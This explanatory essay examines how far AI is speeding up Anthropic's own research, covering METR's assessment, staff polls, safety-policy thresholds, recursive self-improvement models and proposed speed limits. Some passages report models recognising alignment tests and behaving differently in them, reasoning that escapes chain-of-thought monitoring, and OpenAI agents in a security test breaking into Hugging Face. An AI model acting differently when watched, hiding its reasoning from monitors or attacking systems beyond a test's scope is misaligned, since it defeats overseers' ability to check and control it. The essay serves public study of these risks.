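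METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, gives several more reasons for doubt. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The index also concentrates on tasks with verifiable results, and the models may have improved less at other work. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated what a new model could do in practice.

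Most of METR's team settled on "around twice", though not everyone agreed. The team had also seen evidence it could not publish, which is presumably why it was more confident than the index alone would justify.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that the acceleration did not happen because Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster than before. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

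The interviews support both parts of this judgement. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

METR's two estimates together give a rough figure for Claude's effect. If progress is going twice as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be going 1.2 times as fast. The research speed-up for the progress of the models is therefore

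2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old pace, the same calculation would give about 1.2. If it were 3 times the old pace, the result would be about 2.1. These results are slightly too low because researchers already had some AI help during the earlier period.

Most of the speedup came from people working with Claude. METR wrote that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could happen soon (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). This agrees with the experiments on small models, where agents did very well at improving a given recipe but invented little.

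### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only state that a passage was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more Anthropic gets from the same compute. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR thought ideal.

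Anthropic also cancelled part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

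Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and a co-founder, replied on the day METR published. In his post, reprinted by ETV Bharat, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he found the size of the effect hard to determine. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the secrecy on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method. It is less convincing for a single number, such as the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to achieve that gain.

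METR's estimate is still better evidence than anything Anthropic has published on its own. METR chose its own methods, took no money, and had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. But outsiders can examine only the benchmark analysis, and its estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

### Why twelve times the output gives twice the progress

In October, Anthropic staff using its best internal model said in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Their answers are compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress.

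The polls are very weak evidence. People voted with emoji, and METR treated the answers as a loose indication at best. One very high answer can also pull an average far above what most people reported. If five people answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 44, the mean is 12 but the median is 4. Anthropic's March poll used the median, so the two polls don't show that productivity tripled between March and October.

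People also use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. In a post for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa mentions colleagues who have had agents build an interactive diagram of all the tasks in a project, or redo a project's statistics for a single check. If an agent helps someone finish such a job in one hour instead of 20, they may honestly report working 20 times as fast. But if the job is worth only as much as one hour of their normal work, they have gained no more than they would have from an ordinary hour.

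Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test. It compares Anthropic's present AI tools with a world in which the company has no AI help but every technical employee gets four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. By this test, AI makes the staff four times as productive only if Anthropic would find the two equally good. According to the post, this is very unlikely for the models of the time. A researcher who gets four times as much code written could easily fall short of that, because the other parts of the job may go no faster.

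Even a real gain in people's work does not pass fully into the progress of the models, since experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, a labour speed-up of 12 would make progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. A labour speed-up of about 3.5 would double the pace of progress. If METR is right about the doubling and the formula roughly captures the effect of limited chips, exaggerated answers and less valuable work explain most of the difference between 12 and 2, and the need for compute explains the rest.

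The same approach gives an estimate based on code instead of opinions. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that they get no help with the rest of their work.

| Quarter | Code per person | Estimated output per researcher | Estimated pace of progress |
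|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These estimates could easily be too high. In METR's trial in early 2025, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they were allowed to use AI. If Claude's code is still that much longer, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa estimates that each researcher produces between 1.8 and 2.1 times as much. That would make progress about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast. But if Claude also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the last figure in the table rises from 1.8 to 1.9.

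The formula's weights are guesses, and Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions. But his method does not use benchmark scores or Anthropic's polls, and it still suggests that AI had sped up progress by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.9 by spring. The 1.7 calculated from METR's later estimates is within that range.

Anthropic has seen part of the explanation internally. Its employees now write code faster than their colleagues can review it, and they have far more project ideas than the company can pursue.

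### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and responds to dangerous capabilities in its models, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic has been checking whether its overall pace of progress has doubled. In April 2026, it wrote in its technical document for Mythos Preview that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" in that pace.

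That statement is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the March poll. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who were four times as productive would have made progress about 2.1 times as fast, which is over the threshold. Anthropic evidently did not take its staff's estimates at face value when it assessed itself.

In an earlier assessment, its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse answer options, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument concerned full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before that. This is a fair criticism, and METR found acceleration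 of this sort in the autumn.

In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). It still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less sure of that rating because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

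In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used other figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it would have been more informative to tell the public that the figure was roughly two.

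In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' assessment. Her reading of that assessment and Anthropic's policy was that the company had already crossed the threshold.

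Whether Cotra is right depends on the wording. METR's "around twice" covers well-specified tasks, while Anthropic wrote in April of the overall pace. Anthropic also required AI to be the cause of the doubling. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI alone to have doubled it:

2.7 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.7) ≈ 2

That is above METR's central estimate but within the range METR would not have found surprising. Anthropic also required the doubling to be "sustained", and only a year of data was available. So on a strict reading, Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold by October. But an early warning is meant to come before anyone is certain, and because the estimate is so close and so uncertain, it would be safer to act as if the company had crossed it.

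In November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy. Kaplan's article on measuring model capabilities, which included the company's pretraining loss curve, followed on 4 December.

### How much of this is due to Karpathy's team?

Karpathy's team cannot have started the acceleration, because METR dates its start to October 2025, seven months before he joined. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging almost six times as much code as before, and Mythos Preview achieved its 52-fold result in April.

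The team could have contributed to Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October. That was four or five months after Karpathy arrived, long enough for a few successful small experiments to have affected the recipe. He is less likely to have had much influence on Model 2, which finished training in July, because a large run can take ten weeks and researchers have to settle most of the design before it begins.

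Nothing published shows whether Karpathy's team affected any of these models. METR did not give a separate figure for pretraining, and its figure of 1.9 reflects everything that made the finished models better, including reinforcement learning. Even a pretraining figure would combine his team's work with the work of Joseph's other researchers, who were using Claude before Karpathy joined.

Anthropic may be able to make a better estimate. It showed METR data that included measures of pretraining efficiency and the "attribution of progress to specific staff", according to METR, as quoted by thezvi. To isolate the team's effect, Anthropic would have to identify the team's changes and calculate how much compute they saved in a full-size run. It has not published such a figure for any of its teams.

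## Is using Claude this way a step toward recursive self-improvement?

Some commentators connected Karpathy's job with recursive self-improvement on the day he announced it. Alberto wrote, "Anthropic has hired Karpathy to prepare Claude to improve itself," and The Next Web made the same connection. Alberto also played the idea down, calling the work "applied engineering with a measurable feedback loop".

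In June, after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, critics responded to the company's claims in general but did not discuss Karpathy. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that Anthropic's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who expected "a longer journey than Anthropic expects".

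### What people mean by the term

Part of the disagreement comes from conflicting definitions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) blame these for a lot of confusion.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means any use of AI that helps people build better AI. Whitfill and Cunningham list Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. By this definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when researchers first used language models to write code.

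A stricter meaning is that AI does most of the research while people choose the goals and judge the results. Anthropic describes this as one of three possible futures, and in June the company thought it was probably heading there. The other two are a stall in progress and AI that designs and builds its successors alone, which is the only one Anthropic calls "recursive self-improvement". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its research institute, described recursive self-improvement to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* as telling an AI system, "Make a better version of yourself," and leaving it to do so.

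Some people define the term by speed instead, and apply it only if progress keeps accelerating. Full automation would not guarantee that. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind the METR note, that fully automated research can still slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

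Joseph described a team that would use Claude to accelerate pretraining research. That is recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense, since people would be doing research with an AI tool. If Claude came to run most of the experiments, the work would fit the stricter sense too. Joseph did not mention Claude building its successor alone, and METR found in the autumn that most of Anthropic's speed-up came from people working with AI. The team is a step towards full automation only if the remaining human work can also be automated.

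### Clark's forecast

On 4 May 2026, two weeks before Karpathy's announcement, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a frontier model about a 60% chance of being able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He thought researchers might demonstrate the whole process on a smaller model within a year or two.

Clark relied mainly on public test results, which had improved very quickly.

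| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, spring 2026 |
| Reproducing published research (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Length of task a model completes half the time, in human working time | 30 seconds, 2022 | about 12 hours, 2026 |

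AI did less well at a task closer to model development. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small pretrained model and post-trains it for a particular test. The best agents scored 25–28% in April, while the versions post-trained by the small models' developers scored 51%.

Clark concluded from these results that AI could already do much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He was less sure about research, but he argued that AI advances mostly when researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and rarely through brilliant ideas. In his view, an uncreative AI could also do this work, though it would make slower progress than one with good ideas of its own.

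He gave 2027 a lower chance because AI had not yet shown much originality. That reason is weaker now. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by November, AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had stood for 87 years. But most ideas about training a large model can't be checked step by step the way a proof can. In Prime Intellect's August experiment on pretraining, none of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method.

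High test scores can also exaggerate how useful AI is. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark. Clark acknowledged that every benchmark has flaws but said the overall trend mattered more to him than any single result.

### Cotra's extrapolation

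METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In response, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that.

Models improve because developers use more compute and find better methods. Claude mainly helps with the methods. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If growth in compute didn't speed up, doubling the total from two units to four would require three units from better methods, so developers would have to improve methods three times as fast as before.

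Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the search speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour, so tripling its speed would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the required increase at four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compared this to a researcher living through ten days for every day outside.

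This is well above the 3.5 that Greenblatt's simpler formula gives for the same doubling. Cotra's figure would make the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported much easier to believe, but she called her estimate very uncertain, and the staff polls are too informal to settle the question.

Cotra then asked what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better models speeding up the researchers further. Her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That calculation leaves out anything that might slow progress, so it is better evidence of how much is at stake than of when superintelligence will arrive.

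Other forecasters moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had moved his forecast for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi put the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. As recently as February, Thomas Kwa at METR had used a simple model to predict 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

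These forecasts do not independently confirm one another. Lifland and his colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates, and Cotra's argument starts from the same report. If METR overestimated the acceleration, all of them are probably too early.

### What could hold it back

**Compute** is the most familiar limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments are that important, adding many AI researchers might achieve little without more chips.

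In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra labour can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Better methods may also need larger training runs before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

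C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase C until T rises too. Real methods probably depend less on scale than this. Researchers may also have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they could look for methods that work with less compute.

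A company whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips, which loosens the limit. But it also needs data centres to house them, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

**Research judgement** could be harder to automate than coding. Anthropic suggested in June that it might be another skill that models eventually learn, as they learned to explain jokes. It also argued that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned good judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. This is plausible up to a point, but people would then limit the pace.

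The third obstacle is that **the easy gains run out**. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Once the robot has picked the low apples, it helps much less unless it learns to reach higher. They name Karpathy among those who have said that agents only pick low-hanging fruit.

Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a kernel uses half of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Agents could therefore cause a short burst of progress that ends when they have improved everything they are good at improving. Karpathy's agent saved less time in its second round of autoresearch than in its first, but two rounds are far too few to show a trend.

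Finally, progress may depend more on better data than on better code. Agents can filter low-quality web pages out of a dataset, but this improves the dataset only once. New reinforcement learning tasks are a more promising source of gains, and AI could help design them.

METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic covered only the next 12 months. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, METR had little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

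### Karpathy expected gradual change

In October 2025, Patel asked Karpathy on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether a million AI copies of him would cause an intelligence explosion. Karpathy thought they would, but he called it "business as usual" because he believed such an explosion had been going on for decades. He saw AI as a continuation of compilers, code editors and search engines, which had all helped programmers build the next generation of tools.

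He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and could not find one. He said new technologies spread so slowly that their effects blend into the same smooth curve. He expected AI to help keep growth at around 2% a year, without a sudden jump.

Patel replied that AI that could do a person's whole job would be different from a better tool, because it would add billions of workers. He noted that growth had risen from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy was suspicious of the early records and said he was willing to be convinced, but he thought Patel was assuming a jump without historical precedent. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* calls Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because he seemed to reject the premise that such capable AI would exist.

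Karpathy's evidence concerns the whole economy, so little can be inferred from it about the pace of research inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI improves very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of AI research, but slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Anthropic's models could then advance much faster without any visible effect on economic growth.

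### When would progress keep accelerating?

Alberto suggested that each version of Claude might make the next training run 5–10% more efficient. Ten such gains in a row would make training 1.6 to 2.6 times as efficient. The gains would compound, but progress would accelerate only if they became larger or arrived sooner.

Better software allows the same chips to do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. The balance between these effects can be expressed as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability.

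Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research it does each month. To double efficiency, the total effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

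Each doubling takes about 0.82 times as long as the last if r is 1.4, and about 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 10 months with the higher r and 16 months with the lower one, and the gap grows with each further doubling.

| Efficiency reached | Time for this doubling, r = 1.4 | Time for this doubling, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
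| 4 times | 9.8 months | 16.2 months |
| 8 times | 8.1 months | 21.7 months |
| 16 times | 6.6 months | 29.3 months |
| 32 times | 5.4 months | 39.4 months |
| Total time | 3.5 years | 9.9 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. They would take 4.8 years in the first case and more than 53 years in the second. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

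With r at 1.4, the formula allows an infinite number of doublings within about five and a half years. That can't happen in reality, because long before then researchers would run out of improvements or chips would limit them, and r would fall.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, right on the dividing line. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate is that pretraining efficiency triples each year, and the number of staff and chips at AI companies has also roughly tripled each year:

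r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Their paper lists several other estimates of efficiency growth. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give very different values of r.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times, pretraining small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times, pretraining frontier models | 0.8 |
| 3 times, pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times, the whole training process | 1.1 |
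| 10 times, the whole training process | 2.1 |

The available data therefore can't show whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the same efficiency gains imply a lower r.

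### Is Anthropic there yet?

The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research. Today it does only part, so the feedback also depends on how much a better model helps the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

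Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they used the poll in which Anthropic's researchers said AI had made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at

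4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point. This is below the threshold, and they consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. However, it is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting in informal polls that their productivity had doubled again. That would meet the 15% condition if their newest model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5, but the polls are weak evidence.

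METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If the number is 0.6, a 10% improvement in one generation of models leads to a further 6% in the next, then 3.6%, until the effect dies away. If the number is above 1, the effect grows with each generation. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because a company hires more researchers. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and fall below it again as research gets harder.

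### Less time to test each model

The main safety worry is that faster development leaves less time to understand each model before it helps to build the next. Suppose thorough testing takes six months. In the example with r at 1.4, the first four doublings each leave enough time, but the fifth takes only 5.4 months. The developer would then have to test less or delay its research.

Small faults could also build up. Clark calculated that if a method for keeping a model's behaviour safe is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it will be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, so it is more a warning about unchecked automation than a forecast. But correcting errors depends on finding them, and that may be getting harder. METR's *Notes* describe a November study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly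 able to tell the two apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than it would in real use.

Karpathy expected gradual change, but he raised a related worry on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought the most likely outcome was that people would slowly lose their understanding and control of AI systems, as many autonomous systems acted for different people and competed with each other. Slower progress would give people more time to respond but would not remove the problem.

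One reply is that the same agents can speed up safety research. Anthropic's best example is the April project in which Claude agents far outperformed two researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. According to Wilbin's summary of an October 2025 interview, Cotra argued for planning how to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates.

This would help, but safety research may not speed up as much as pretraining research. An agent that works on pretraining can check its results against the loss, but there is no equally good score for whether a model is honest or will stay under control. The result of the April project also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A company would also have to give safety research enough agents and chips, and METR was unable to check whether Anthropic does.

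Sam McCandlish argued in his reply to METR, reprinted by ETV Bharat, that outside evaluators with more access can form a clearer picture and draw attention to an acceleration like this one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has also committed to making its models harder to steal and to monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time AI has doubled the rate of progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

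Monitoring is useful only if the results arrive in time for someone to act on them. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company finished training at least one new model, and probably two, judging by the dates in The Indian Express. Permanent evaluators inside the company could react sooner than a team that visits once and then writes a report.

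## What has become of the team since May 2026?

Little information about Karpathy's team has become public since he joined Anthropic. Neither he nor the company appears to have announced the team's members, size or findings. If the team has published a paper or advertised a job under its own name, few people seem to have noticed. METR's autumn assessment of research at Anthropic gives no separate figure for the team.

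For a while it was unclear whether Karpathy was still at Anthropic. In late July, Wallstreetcn reported that he had deleted Anthropic from his online profile and speculated that he had left, 68 days after joining. This was weak evidence, since people edit their profiles for many reasons. He does not seem to have announced a departure, and biographies still listed Anthropic as his employer after his fortieth birthday in October.

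Karpathy does not seem to have set a date for returning to education either. Biographies now give 2026 as the end of his time at Eureka Labs, but that may only reflect his new job. The future of the company and its unfinished course, LLM101n, is unclear.

This silence is poor evidence of success or failure, because Anthropic guards its pretraining methods closely and is becoming more careful. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

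### Karpathy's October post

In an October post, Karpathy attributed people's strong disagreement about what AI can do to differences in the systems they had used, according to Business Today. He estimated that about 6 billion people, three quarters of the world, had barely tried a language model, and that another one to two billion used free tools for tasks such as web research and writing. He estimated that about 20 million people, or one in 400, used frontier-grade models for professional work in programming and mathematics. Many of them still had no access to the most advanced systems, which AI companies keep for internal use.

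Karpathy wrote that advanced AI could do some work in weeks that would once have taken leading experts years. He added that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, while a few felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

In March, Karpathy had worried that an outsider's judgment would drift because the labs work on things outsiders have not seen. Seven months later, he was describing that gap from inside a lab. His account is better informed as a result, but he now works for a company that benefits when people believe its unreleased systems are extraordinary.

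He also wrote that when thousands of agents work together on a complex project, people struggle to review what they produce. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Karpathy wrote in October that people were still doing the "archeology" of the incident. He also thought mathematicians might be busy for a while with 722 manuscripts on frontier mathematics.

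Pretraining research could have the same problem. If 100 agents each ran 12 five-minute experiments an hour, the rate of Karpathy's autoresearch program, and found something worth keeping as often as his agent did, 20 times in 700 experiments, they would produce about 820 changes a day. At ten minutes each, checking them by hand would take 137 hours, a full day's work for 17 people. Longer experiments would produce fewer changes, but each would probably need a more careful check. Measuring the loss can automatically reject most of the bad ideas, but it can't show whether a change will break another team's software or make the model harder to monitor.

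### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September, while METR was still at work inside the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo* gives his grounds as recursive self-improvement and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had raised its security and alignment standards for its next generation of models and needed time to meet them. He said that no incident had prompted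 the decision, and that the delay would be longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). According to Mathur, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It is unclear whether any of them came from Karpathy's group.

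A delay to one large run need not slow the research behind it. Researchers test most ideas on smaller models, so they can carry on while the big run waits, perhaps with more chips than usual. If pretraining efficiency triples each year, which is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, six more weeks of research would make the recipe

3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14

times as efficient. A ten-week run would then finish about eight days sooner, recovering eight of the 42 days lost. The gain would be smaller if the people who moved to safety work had been finding many of the improvements.

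Another of Anthropic's new measures could affect Karpathy's team more. Mathur reports that the company is assessing whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. For example, a new architecture might lower the loss by letting the model do more of its reasoning internally. Developers would then have less written reasoning to check for signs of misbehaviour.

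Amodei also wants a law limiting the speed of AI self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Under such a law, Karpathy's team would have to keep using an older Claude for pretraining research until the wait ended.

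The cost of waiting would depend on how much each new model helps. Suppose a much better model arrives every six months and the wait is three months, so that researchers spend half their time with the older one. If the new model makes them x times as fast as the old one did, their average speed, compared with having no wait, is

(0.5 + 0.5x) / x

They lose about 8% of their speed if x is 1.2 and 25% if x is 2. The rule would therefore slow research most when each model contributes most to its successor, which is when Amodei thinks companies need the extra time.

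### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit in his November article for OpenAI. AI companies would agree on a level of pretraining loss and promise not to go below it until developers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, the companies would set the next limit.

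Pachocki chose loss because he thinks new and surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects nobody is testing for them yet. Benchmarks for particular skills stop being useful once models master them, but loss should stay informative, whether people or AI systems did the research.

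Pachocki was especially concerned about AI doing algorithmic research on pretraining, which is very close to the job Joseph described for Karpathy's team. Researchers in this field have often missed simple ideas for years. Once OpenAI's models were good enough, they began solving one open mathematical problem after another. Pachocki thought a similar burst of pretraining advances was conceivable as early as 2027, and he doubted that AI would speed up work on alignment and monitoring enough to keep pace.

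Companies would first need to make their figures comparable, since they measure loss on different texts and divide them into tokens differently. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that companies with different tokenizers compare bits per byte, the measure used in autoresearch. Companies would also need to share a test text and keep it out of their training data.

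Kaplan answered on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. thezvi had thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December, because securities law restricts what a company can say just after listing its shares. Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

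His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger without changing its pretraining loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to IT之家. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's similar index. At that rate, the ten-point rise is equivalent to making training about 4.7 times as efficient. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed it but stopped GPT-4.5, a weaker model with a lower loss.

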